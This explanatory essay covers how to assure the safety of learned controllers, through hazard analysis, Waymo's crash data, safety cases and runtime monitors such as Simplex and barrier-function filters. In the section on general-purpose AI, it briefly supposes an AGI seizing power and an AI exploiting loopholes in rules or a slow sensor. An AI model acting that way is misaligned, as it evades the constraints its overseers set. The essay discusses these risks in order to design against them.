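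A mathematical proof avoids the problem of test hours because it covers every input in a given range. Suppose a small network reads the pressure in the gas vessel and decides whether to close the valve. Verification software may be able to prove that the network closes it for every reading above 8 bar. For some small controllers, such a proof could be much better evidence than any test. Littlewood and Strigini's main reservation is that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings. The vessel may still burst if the pressure sensor sticks at 5 bar, even though the proof is correct.

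Proofs help less with a network that detects pedestrians, because there is no complete specification for it to meet. Engineers can try to prove narrower properties, for instance that slightly brightening a particular picture does not change the network's answer, but such a proof does not show that the answer is correct.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

The remaining option is to put the controller into service and count the accidents. This can produce very good evidence, but the public bears the risk while companies collect it, much as it did during the century of accidents behind Pinker's statistics.

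Waymo's figures come from 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of who was at fault. It builds the human benchmark from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most.

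| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The percentages imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three crashes with a serious injury or death where they would have had 58. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent.

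Human drivers do not report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate using a federal estimate that 32 percent go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three quarters. Waymo does not adjust the other two rows, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to Waymo.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. From federal crash reports, it kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, 22 percent of the 736 it reviewed from all companies. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer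 injury crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The analysis was independent, but it relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies do not have to disclose theirs, so the analysis is hard to repeat for them.

Some critics think the benchmark is too easy because the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Such braking seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, because Waymo says it halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. Waymo also cites an insurance study, led by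 the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that an average failure rate can hide hot spots, such as a transfer of risk from one group of people to another. Measuring the average more precisely would not solve this problem. Waymo's data show no transfer to pedestrians, whose injury crashes fell by 93 percent. But risk could still shift to road workers on freeways, and a total for city streets would not reveal it.

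The comparison with humans also sets a much lower bar than functional safety standards do. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles per hour, which is only a guess, the human benchmark for serious crashes is about four per million hours, roughly forty times the highest dangerous failure rate that SIL 3 permits. At that speed, all of Waymo's driving would amount to about 14 million hours, less than half of what a failure-free test for SIL 3 requires.

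### Whether the data support a claim about deaths

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its total of 271 million miles is just under the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require if nobody has died, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Even with no deaths, the data could only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a death rate above 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is practically the national average that Kalra and Paddock used. That average also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets.

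Given the fall in serious crashes, Waymo's cars are probably involved in fewer deaths than human drivers would be over the same distance. Speeding, drunkenness and distraction cause many fatal crashes, and the software is designed not to speed and can't get drunk or distracted. But this inference from less severe crashes assumes that the software's rare failures are not unusually deadly, and three serious crashes are too few to check that assumption.

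## What can hazard analysis find when the controller is learned?

Testers can count a controller's failures only in the situations they test. To identify dangerous situations, engineers use hazard analysis, a structured search for hazards and their causes before and during design. The older methods depend on knowing how each part can fail, and nobody knows that in any useful detail for a neural network. A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts with the accidents people want to prevent. It lets engineers write sensible rules for a learned controller without understanding the network, although they won't know how often the controller will break them.

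### Methods that start from failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. Engineers list what each part of the gas vessel does, how it could fail (the shutdown valve could stick open, for example) and what would happen next. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to notice, then multiply the scores and deal with the highest products first. A valve that sticks open might get 10 × 3 × 7 = 210.

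A fault tree works downwards from the accident to its causes. The gas vessel, for example, bursts only if the pressure passes the limit and the shutdown system fails, and the shutdown system fails if its sensor, computer or valve fails. Engineers estimate a probability for each event at the bottom of the tree and combine them. The earlier figures for the vessel give one burst in 50,000 years.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the design piece by piece and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For the combination "more pressure", the team discusses what could cause it, what harm it could do, and whether existing protection is enough.

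FMEA needs a list of the ways each part can fail. A quantitative fault tree also needs a probability for each failure, and HAZOP needs a clear idea of what the design should do, so that the team can recognise a deviation. Manufacturers' records can supply much of this information for a valve. A neural network has one obvious failure mode, sending the wrong command. Listing it in an FMEA table is correct but not very useful, because nobody can say when it will happen or how likely it is. HAZOP works a little better, since a team can discuss "more flow" without knowing why the controller commanded it.

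These methods already had trouble with ordinary software. Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of a program, developed STPA partly for this reason. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Unfolding the landing legs produced false signals in the very sensitive touchdown sensors. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had failed. The sensors behaved as expected, but the software requirements didn't mention the false signals. Slides hosted by INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, use the same accident to distinguish safety from reliability. A machine can do exactly what its designers specified and still crash, and an FMEA that looks only for broken parts can miss this kind of accident.

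A learned controller is an extreme case of the same problem, because when it sends a dangerous command, its network is usually computing what training made it compute.

### How STPA works

STPA is a four-step hazard analysis that treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens because nothing kept the system within safe limits, whether or not a part broke.

Engineers first identify the losses, which are outcomes that the people involved refuse to accept, such as a death or the destruction of a plant, and then the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that the designers can influence and that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Pressure above 8 bar in a vessel is a hazard, but a crowd standing next to the vessel isn't if the designers can't influence who stands there. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint on the whole system: the pressure must not exceed 8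 bar.

Next, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A human operator sets the target pressure for the learned controller, which sends commands to the inlet valve. Information such as the pressure reading travels back up the structure. Including the operator matters because many accidents involve a person who never received the right information.

The engineers then go through every command and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Opening the valve is harmless at 3 bar and dangerous at 7.9. There are four types:

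- the controller does not give a command that safety requires;
- it gives a command that is unsafe in that context, or gives too much or too little of it;
- it gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or continues for too long.

Leveson and Thomas say that these types are provably complete. Reversing each unsafe action gives a constraint on the controller.

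Engineers ask why any of this would happen only in the last step, when they write causal scenarios, which the handbook calls loss scenarios. The controller's hardware might fail, its decision rule might be bad, or another controller might send it a wrong instruction. The controller might also have wrong information about the process, often because a sensor reading is false, late or missing. Other scenarios cover correct commands that never take effect, for example because the valve has jammed.

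According to the handbook, every comparison so far has found that STPA identifies all the causes that the traditional methods find, plus many more, and costs much less. The handbook does not cite the comparisons individually, and Leveson, who co-wrote it, invented the method, so the claim deserves some caution. The argument for using STPA on a learned controller doesn't depend on that claim.

### The gas vessel as an example

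Suppose a company trains the vessel's controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn a high score, called the reward. Every second the controller reads the pressure and sets how far the inlet valve opens. The reward is higher when the pressure is steady and lower when the valve moves a lot, because movement wears the valve out.

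The loss is death or injury to people near the vessel, and the hazard is pressure above 8 bar. The table covers one command, which reduces the valve's opening, and its figures are invented.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Causal scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller leaves the opening unchanged while the pressure rises past 7 bar. | The pressure sensor has stuck at 5 bar. | It must reduce the opening whenever the pressure is above 7 bar and rising. |
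| Given, but unsafe | It reduces the opening too little while the outlet is blocked. | The simulator never included a blocked outlet, so small corrections always worked in training. | It must close the valve completely at 7.5 bar. |
| Wrong time | It starts reducing the opening ten seconds after the pressure passes 7 bar. | The reward penalised valve movement, so training favoured waiting. | It must start within two seconds. |
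| Wrong duration | It closes the valve but reopens it while the outlet is still blocked. | The gas cools, the pressure dips, and the network responds as if the blockage had cleared. | It must keep the valve closed until gas can flow out again. |

The company's engineers could write all four constraints without examining the network. The constraints involve only pressures, times and a valve, so they would be the same for a hand-written program or a person turning a handwheel.

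They are also useful straight away. The controller reads only the pressure, so it can't meet the last constraint without a sensor that detects whether the outlet is clear. A second sensor could help if the first one sticks. The simulator and the tests should include a blocked outlet, and the penalty for valve movement shouldn't apply near the limit. These changes are still needed even though the vessel has a separate shutdown valve and process plants usually put several layers of protection around such a vessel. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work when it is needed.

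With a network, the hard part is establishing the causal scenarios, because engineers can't read a rule from its parameters. The explanation about valve wear is therefore only a plausible guess. Running the controller can show that it waits, but not why.

Even if the four types are complete, the list of contexts is not, because somebody has to think of each one, such as the blocked outlet. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios to help reviewers find gaps and keep beginners from getting stuck, which suggests that this step was difficult before neural networks. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis by adding data collection and the training process to the control structure, and by modeling individual layers of the network to look for root causes. The paper tries this on an automatic emergency braking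 system.

Hazard analysis can take months. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts, two of them specialists in reinforcement learning, met regularly from February to August 2023 to complete two analyses. One covered a research-stage learned controller for insulin injection.

### Why STPA gives no failure rates

STPA is a worst-case method, so it contains no probabilities. The table above would be the same for a controller that lets the pressure pass the limit once in ten years and for one that does so every month. Engineers have to run the two controllers and count how often the pressure passes the limit to tell them apart.

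In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) at Michigan Technological University combined the two kinds of work. They trained a simulated delivery drone to fly through a forest and land. They couldn't divide the network, so they divided the mission into three parts: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they listed unsafe actions of all four types, such as turning too late. Then they made the drone fly past a tree in increasingly strong wind.

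| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 percent. The team attributes most of the failures to the drone turning too little or too much, but this doesn't explain why the network made those errors.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That seems generous, because 5 percent of flights failed at that wind speed, and even in calm air the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum they had set. The calm-air result comes from 20 flights, which rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. They acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find every dangerous scenario, and that the real world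 may contain some that the simulator can't reproduce. They planned to retrain the drone in wind but do not report the results.

### AMLAS-RL and the safety case

An assessor can't judge whether a controller is acceptable from hazards, constraints and test results alone. Engineers in several industries therefore write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning. It suits networks that learn from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

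The method has six stages. Engineers define what the controller must do to keep the whole system safe, translate this into requirements for the learned part, plan the data, train the controller, verify it, and check it again inside the complete system. Each stage contributes part of the argument, and after a failure, the team returns to an earlier stage.

The data stage changes most, because a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to inspect. The developers write a training plan and a test plan instead. A separate verification team writes its own plan, which the developers are not allowed to see while they are building the controller. This prevents them from training the controller to pass the verification team's specific tests.

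The demonstration uses a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in zones that could damage its cargo. A HAZOP produced the limit on time in those zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials, and the verification team then ran 500 from random positions and 250 from close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers' test | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
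|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met the requirements in the random trials but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues say that the team should revise its plans. In a sense the method worked, because the second team found a weakness that the developers' tests had missed.

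However, the demonstration also shows how easily a safety case can look stronger than it is. The requirement limits the time a vehicle may spend in unsafe zones, but the test result is an average, and an average of 16 steps is compatible with many missions that far exceed 20. A score of 60.2 percent in 1,000 trials doesn't show that the true rate is at least 60 percent, because a vehicle with a true rate of 58 percent could score that by luck. The targets are also far looser than those in functional safety, where designers discuss failures per million hours. The researchers did not repeat the cycle with an improved controller and left trials with a physical robot for later.

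### What practitioners make of these methods

Two small interview studies from 2022 suggest that people who build AI like the idea of hazard analysis more than they use it.

*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports half-hour interviews with eight people. Four worked in industry, including the safety lead of a large self-driving car company, three were consultants, and one taught software engineering. The researchers had approached 37 people, mostly through personal contacts, and think many were reluctant to discuss known risks because of legal liability.

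All eight interviewees thought it important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that the company tracked. They said that formal analysis happens mainly in regulated industries, such as aerospace, and that some organisations avoid looking for hazards so that nobody can blame them for having known. Teams recorded their work in spreadsheets. One interviewee had introduced a new method at a company that appreciated it but found it too complicated for its schedule. Another said that the work never ends, because developers change a system by the time a team has reviewed it. Teams also struggled to divide opaque machine-learning systems into components, as FMEA requires. Eight interviews can't show how common any of this is, and a wider survey of safety practitioners is better evidence.

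Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 people who work with machine learning at six companies what they think of FMEA and STPA. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers, and only two were engineers. In interviews that usually lasted an hour, the interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewees then talked through how they would apply the methods to a system they had assessed.

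Most participants welcomed the structure. They liked that STPA begins with losses and the people who suffer them, and some praised its four types of unsafe action. With FMEA, they could list the steps of developing a model, such as collecting data, but not the functions inside the model, and they doubted they could think of every failure mode. Several wondered how either method would work for a system with no defined use, such as a large language model. One product manager said companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" to do this work.

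These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering. The interviews were about social and ethical harm, such as discrimination, not actuators. The interviewees also had too little time to give proper feedback on STPA's causal scenarios, the step that is hardest with a neural network. Rismani and colleagues therefore show that the methods appeal to AI staff, but not that the staff can carry them out.

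### Can anyone write the specification?

The interviewees' doubt about systems with no defined use is central to a dispute over general-purpose AI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter in 2021 that AI safety researchers were making a terrible mistake by rejecting the practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he urged them to write a proper specification, even if it was painful, and imagined hundreds of pages describing how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

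Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He was once a physicist at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. His colleagues knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They understood how each one worked well enough to predict its measurements, and they checked those predictions against many tests.

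Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a capable human can, doesn't allow the first of these steps. Byrnes takes the example of an AGI that founds and runs a company. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for Amazon in 1994, because it would have had to cover a cloud computing business that didn't exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things that its owners hadn't thought of and so couldn't have specified.

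He still considers the engineers' methods the bare minimum for AI companies, because an AGI with the opportunity to seize power would have to behave well the first time, just as the solar probe had to work the first time. He thinks a specification would have to describe the AI's motivation or disposition instead of its actions, and he admits that he doesn't know how to write one.

One reader replied that Leveson's methods avoid the problem because engineers need to specify only the outcomes they refuse to accept and the states in which those outcomes become possible, not everything a system does. For example, if lightning must not strike a machine, they design it never to be outdoors in a thunderstorm.

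Byrnes's essay answers a similar objection. A clever AI that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, the list is unnecessary because "Don't do bad things" would work just as well. Nobody knows how to make an AI obey either the letter or the spirit with the reliability that engineers expect of a bridge.

The reader seems to be right about the gas vessel. A written pressure limit covers almost everything engineers mean by it, and the controller can affect the pressure only through one valve. Careless wording can still leave a loophole. If the constraint refers to the sensor's reading rather than the pressure itself, training may produce a controller that exploits a slow sensor. But engineers can find and fix a mistake like that.

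The reply works less well as an AI gains more ways to act. Suppose the AI that sets the valve can also edit the alarm settings and send instructions to the maintenance contractor. A control structure that includes everything it could do would soon be too large to draw, and the AI could cause some accidents without using the valve. Byrnes's argument is strong for such a system and weak for the simple controller, even if both contain the same network, because its strength depends on whether engineers can list the AI's possible commands and measure the hazard. A company can ensure that they can do both by restricting the AI to a few commands that separate equipment can check and overrule, though this makes the AI less useful.

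## Can a simple safety system make an unpredictable controller acceptable?

Engineers can leave a learned controller as it is and add separate equipment that checks its commands and overrules the dangerous ones. They call this runtime assurance because the equipment enforces safety while the machine runs. It can work very well when the machine can stop quickly and its hazards are easy to measure, but it is much less effective when the machine cannot safely stop or its sensors cannot detect the danger.

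### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is Simplex. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine most of the time, and a backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking. Before each command takes effect, a monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If it could not, a switch gives control to the backup. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The shutdown valve on the gas vessel follows a similar principle, and process plants have long used independent trips like it.

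F-16 fighters have carried such a system since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The complex controller in this case was the pilot. The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, without working out why it was diving.

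Engineers must verify the monitor, the backup and the switch rigorously, but they need not verify the complex controller to the same standard, because the safety guarantee holds whatever that controller does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work does not get harder as the complex controller grows more complicated, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. This is a big advantage with neural networks, because retraining one undermines its earlier test results but does not affect the proof about the monitor.

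The proof also assumes that the monitor and the backup keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that both have to execute in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Running them on a remote server would be unwise. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, conclude that fast safety loops usually have to stay on or near the machine.

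In some designs, even the backup can be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. The backup keeps proposing escape routes, and a checker accepts only those that end in a safe state. If a new proposal fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed. In a simulated group of F-16s controlled by neural networks, this method provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee still depends on the checker and its model of the aircraft being correct.

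ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, applies these ideas in aviation. Hobbs and colleagues call it the first runtime assurance standard from the standards organisation ASTM. They see Simplex as a near-term route to certification for controllers that existing methods cannot verify. The standard's architecture allows several backups, such as one that avoids the ground and one that avoids other aircraft. Its second version also allows for designs that adjust a command instead of switching controllers.

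The quality of the complex controller still matters under runtime assurance. As with the gas vessel's shutdown valve, the more often the backup has to take over from the AI, the more often an imperfect backup will fail.

### A braking example

A warehouse robot shows what the monitor has to calculate. The robot is moving at speed v towards an obstacle. Its brakes take τ seconds to act and then slow it at a rate of a. It travels vτ before the brakes act and v²/(2a) while they slow it down, so it may keep its speed only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

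d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

If τ is 0.1 seconds and a is 2 m/s², the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 m/s but only 0.35 metres from 1 m/s.

A robot half a metre from a wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the collision. In the terms of *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), its state is admissible but not recoverable. To keep the robot within the recoverable states, the monitor must predict the robot's state one step ahead.

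Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second while the AI keeps commanding 2 m/s. When the robot is 1.5 metres from the obstacle, it will be 1.3 metres away at the next check, which still leaves room to stop, so the monitor accepts the command. When the robot is 1.3 metres away, it would be 1.1 metres away at the next check, which is too close, so the switch applies the brakes. The robot rolls 0.2 metres before the brakes act, needs another metre to stop, and ends up 0.1 metres from the obstacle. If the monitor had waited for one more check, the robot would have hit the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s.

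The calculation is one line of arithmetic using a distance and a speed, so an engineer can verify it without knowing anything about the network that controls the robot.

### Control barrier functions

Braking fully at the last moment is safe but rough. Hobbs and colleagues mention that it can wear actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. A simple switch may also flip back and forth between the two controllers. A control barrier function lets the safety system step in earlier and change the command by less.

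Engineers first define a function h(x) of the machine's state x, such that the state counts as safe when h(x) ≥ 0. For the warehouse robot, h can be the spare distance:

h = d − vτ − v²/(2a)

They then require

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. When the robot has plenty of spare distance, this rule lets it use the distance up quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of loss also approaches zero, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

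If the AI's command satisfies the rule, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest command that does. Mathematically, it chooses the command u that minimises (u − u_AI)² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh, where u_AI is the AI's command.

For the robot, u is acceleration. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so the rule works out as

u ≤ (αh − v) / (τ + v/a)

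The table gives this limit for a robot moving at 2 m/s, with α set to 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 m | 4 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 3.2 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 2.2 m | 1 m | −0.9 m/s² |
| 1.2 m | 0 | −1.8 m/s² |

Therefore, if the AI commands a steady 2 m/s, the filter does not intervene until the robot is 3.2 metres from the obstacle, when it starts to brake gently. With α set to 4, it would start braking at 1.7 metres and brake harder.

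The difficult part is finding a suitable h. In every safe state, the actuators must be able to carry out at least one command that satisfies the rule. This h meets that condition because it never requires more than the 2 m/s² that the brakes can deliver. Distance alone would not work, because a robot can be some way from an obstacle and already moving too fast to stop. For an arm with seven joints in a cluttered room, finding a suitable h is a research problem.

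Specialists disagree about how smooth such filters are in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say these filters eliminate the flipping, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the filters' drawbacks and recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power.

### Filters around general-purpose robot policies

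Researchers have put such filters around vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Two papers from September 2026 use the same model, π0.5, without retraining it to avoid obstacles. Both test it mainly in simulation, where a robot arm has to move some objects on a table without touching others.

The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) keeps a robot's gripper, wrist and forearm away from one hazard, which moves in most of the tests. A second AI model names the hazard, and a detector finds it in the camera picture. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-dimensional map of the occupied space and keeps the whole arm, along with anything it holds, out of that space.

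| Experiment | Filter | Runs with a collision | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | Off | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| | On | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Off | 76.9% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| | On | 8.8% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The two experiments define a collision differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. In both, the filter prevented most collisions with little or no drop in the overall completion rate. But in one of the four groups of tasks that Wilkinson and colleagues ran, completion fell from 49.5 to 39 percent. Some failures happened because the model kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

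Both teams also tested real arms. Agarwal reports that the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. In Wilkinson and colleagues' test, the arm twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace, and h stayed positive throughout. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single trial.

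The improvements are large but fall far short of what functional safety requires. A continuously operating safety function at SIL 1, the least strict level, may fail dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours. With the better of these filters, the arm still collided in about one in eleven short tasks. Most of those collisions would not injure anyone, but an arm that hits objects this often is not ready to work beside people.

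Better sensing alone would not have prevented all the collisions in Agarwal's tests. In the condition where the hazard moved 300 millimetres away, the arm collided in 46 percent of runs without the filter and 22.4 percent with it. When the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and position, the rate was still 18.4 percent. The remaining collisions may be partly due to the unguarded elbow and upper arm, or to approximations in the model of how the arm moves. The filter also has no verified backup. If no command satisfies all its constraints, it lets the AI's original command through, whereas a Simplex system would switch to its backup controller.

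### Dangers that the safety system cannot detect

If a person steps out from behind a shelf 0.8 metres ahead of a robot moving at 2 m/s, the robot cannot stop in time, however good its monitor is. Engineers can lower the speed limit near blind corners, and the braking formula allows 1.6 m/s when the robot can see 0.8 metres ahead. But people move too. The robot takes 1.1 seconds to stop from 2 m/s, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 metres in that time, so the robot needs about 3 metres of clear space.

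Detecting people may require machine learning. A laser scanner can measure the distance to whatever is in front of it, but a robot that has to treat people differently from boxes must first tell them apart. The monitor then depends on a neural network, which makes the monitor much harder to verify. Experiments can hide this problem by giving a filter perfect information. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter that has to avoid a moving person using onboard observations, while the two filters it is compared with receive the person's true position from the simulator.

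Even a good detector has to be given the right object to look for. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the AI model that names the hazard in Agarwal's system gave the same plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) relies on AI even more. Its filter uses the robot model's own attention (the parts of the picture that the model weights most heavily) to identify the object the arm is supposed to pick up, and stops treating that object as an obstacle. If the model attends to the wrong object, the filter may let the arm reach it. Simplex separates the monitor from the complex controller to prevent shared mistakes of this kind.

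Other dangers do not show up in positions and speeds. A laboratory robot that hands a technician the wrong chemical may follow the same path at the same speed as one that hands over the right chemical, in which case no function of distance and speed can distinguish the two.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains filters to enforce constraints that people state in words. On collision-avoidance tasks, the robot had fewer collisions with a filter than without one, but it still collided often in two tasks when the filter relied on camera images. The filters are also learned systems, so they would need assurance of their own.

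Engineers can sometimes turn a question of meaning into a measurement. A barcode reader could compare each bottle with the technician's order, and a lock could keep the gripper closed if they differ. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar on a larger scale in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Large AI models would help build an explicit description of the objects in a scene and their relationships, and software would check that description against safety rules. The models would not control the machine directly. The researchers acknowledge that sensor noise and distribution shift would cause errors in the description. The approach seems promising for a laboratory with labelled bottles, but the rules would be much harder to write for a household robot that must never hand a toddler anything dangerous.

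### Machines that cannot simply stop

The warehouse robot is an easy case because it is usually safe when it stands still. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup may fly it in circles while someone finds a better solution. A balancing robot falls over if its motors lose power, which is one reason it needs its own standard.

Stopping a robot arm can be dangerous even if the arm is bolted to the floor, for example when it is halfway through pouring acid. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, advises companies to approve a way out of each action in advance, then test the robot by withdrawing, at random moments, its permission to act and checking whether it leaves the action as planned.

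Backups can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If separate backups handle the two dangers, the aircraft may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. A single backup that considers both could choose a better manoeuvre, but would cost more and take longer to develop. Each additional danger the safety system must handle makes it more complicated, and its simplicity was the main reason for trusting it.

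### Wrong assumptions and false alarms

The braking rule also depends on the brakes delivering 2 m/s². If a wet floor halves their effect, a robot that starts braking from 2 m/s at a distance of 1.2 metres will hit the obstacle at 1.4 m/s, even though the monitor worked as designed. Hobbs and colleagues describe robust barrier functions, which keep the machine safe under every disturbance within a stated range. Engineers have to choose that range. If they plan for a wet floor, the robot needs 2.2 metres instead of 1.2, and on most days it will slow down for obstacles it could easily have avoided.

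This caution can keep the robot from finishing its work. When Agarwal tested the filter's wider arm coverage around stationary hazards, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but did not finish the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 percent. False alarms also interrupt work. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift, so one false alarm per 100,000 checks would stop the robot about three times a shift.

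The developers of the F-16 system took nuisance alarms seriously. They ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which they can do. They can also select a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the off switch was important in winning the pilots' trust.

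It makes sense to leave these choices to a trained pilot whose own life is at stake. A warehouse manager who is tired of unnecessary stops could make the robot faster by raising the assumed braking rate from 1 to 2 m/s², but the extra risk would fall on the people who walk past it. Engineers can lock the setting or log every change to it. If someone raises it anyway, the proof that the monitor keeps the robot safe no longer applies on a wet floor.

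## How do process plants let AI operate valves and pumps?

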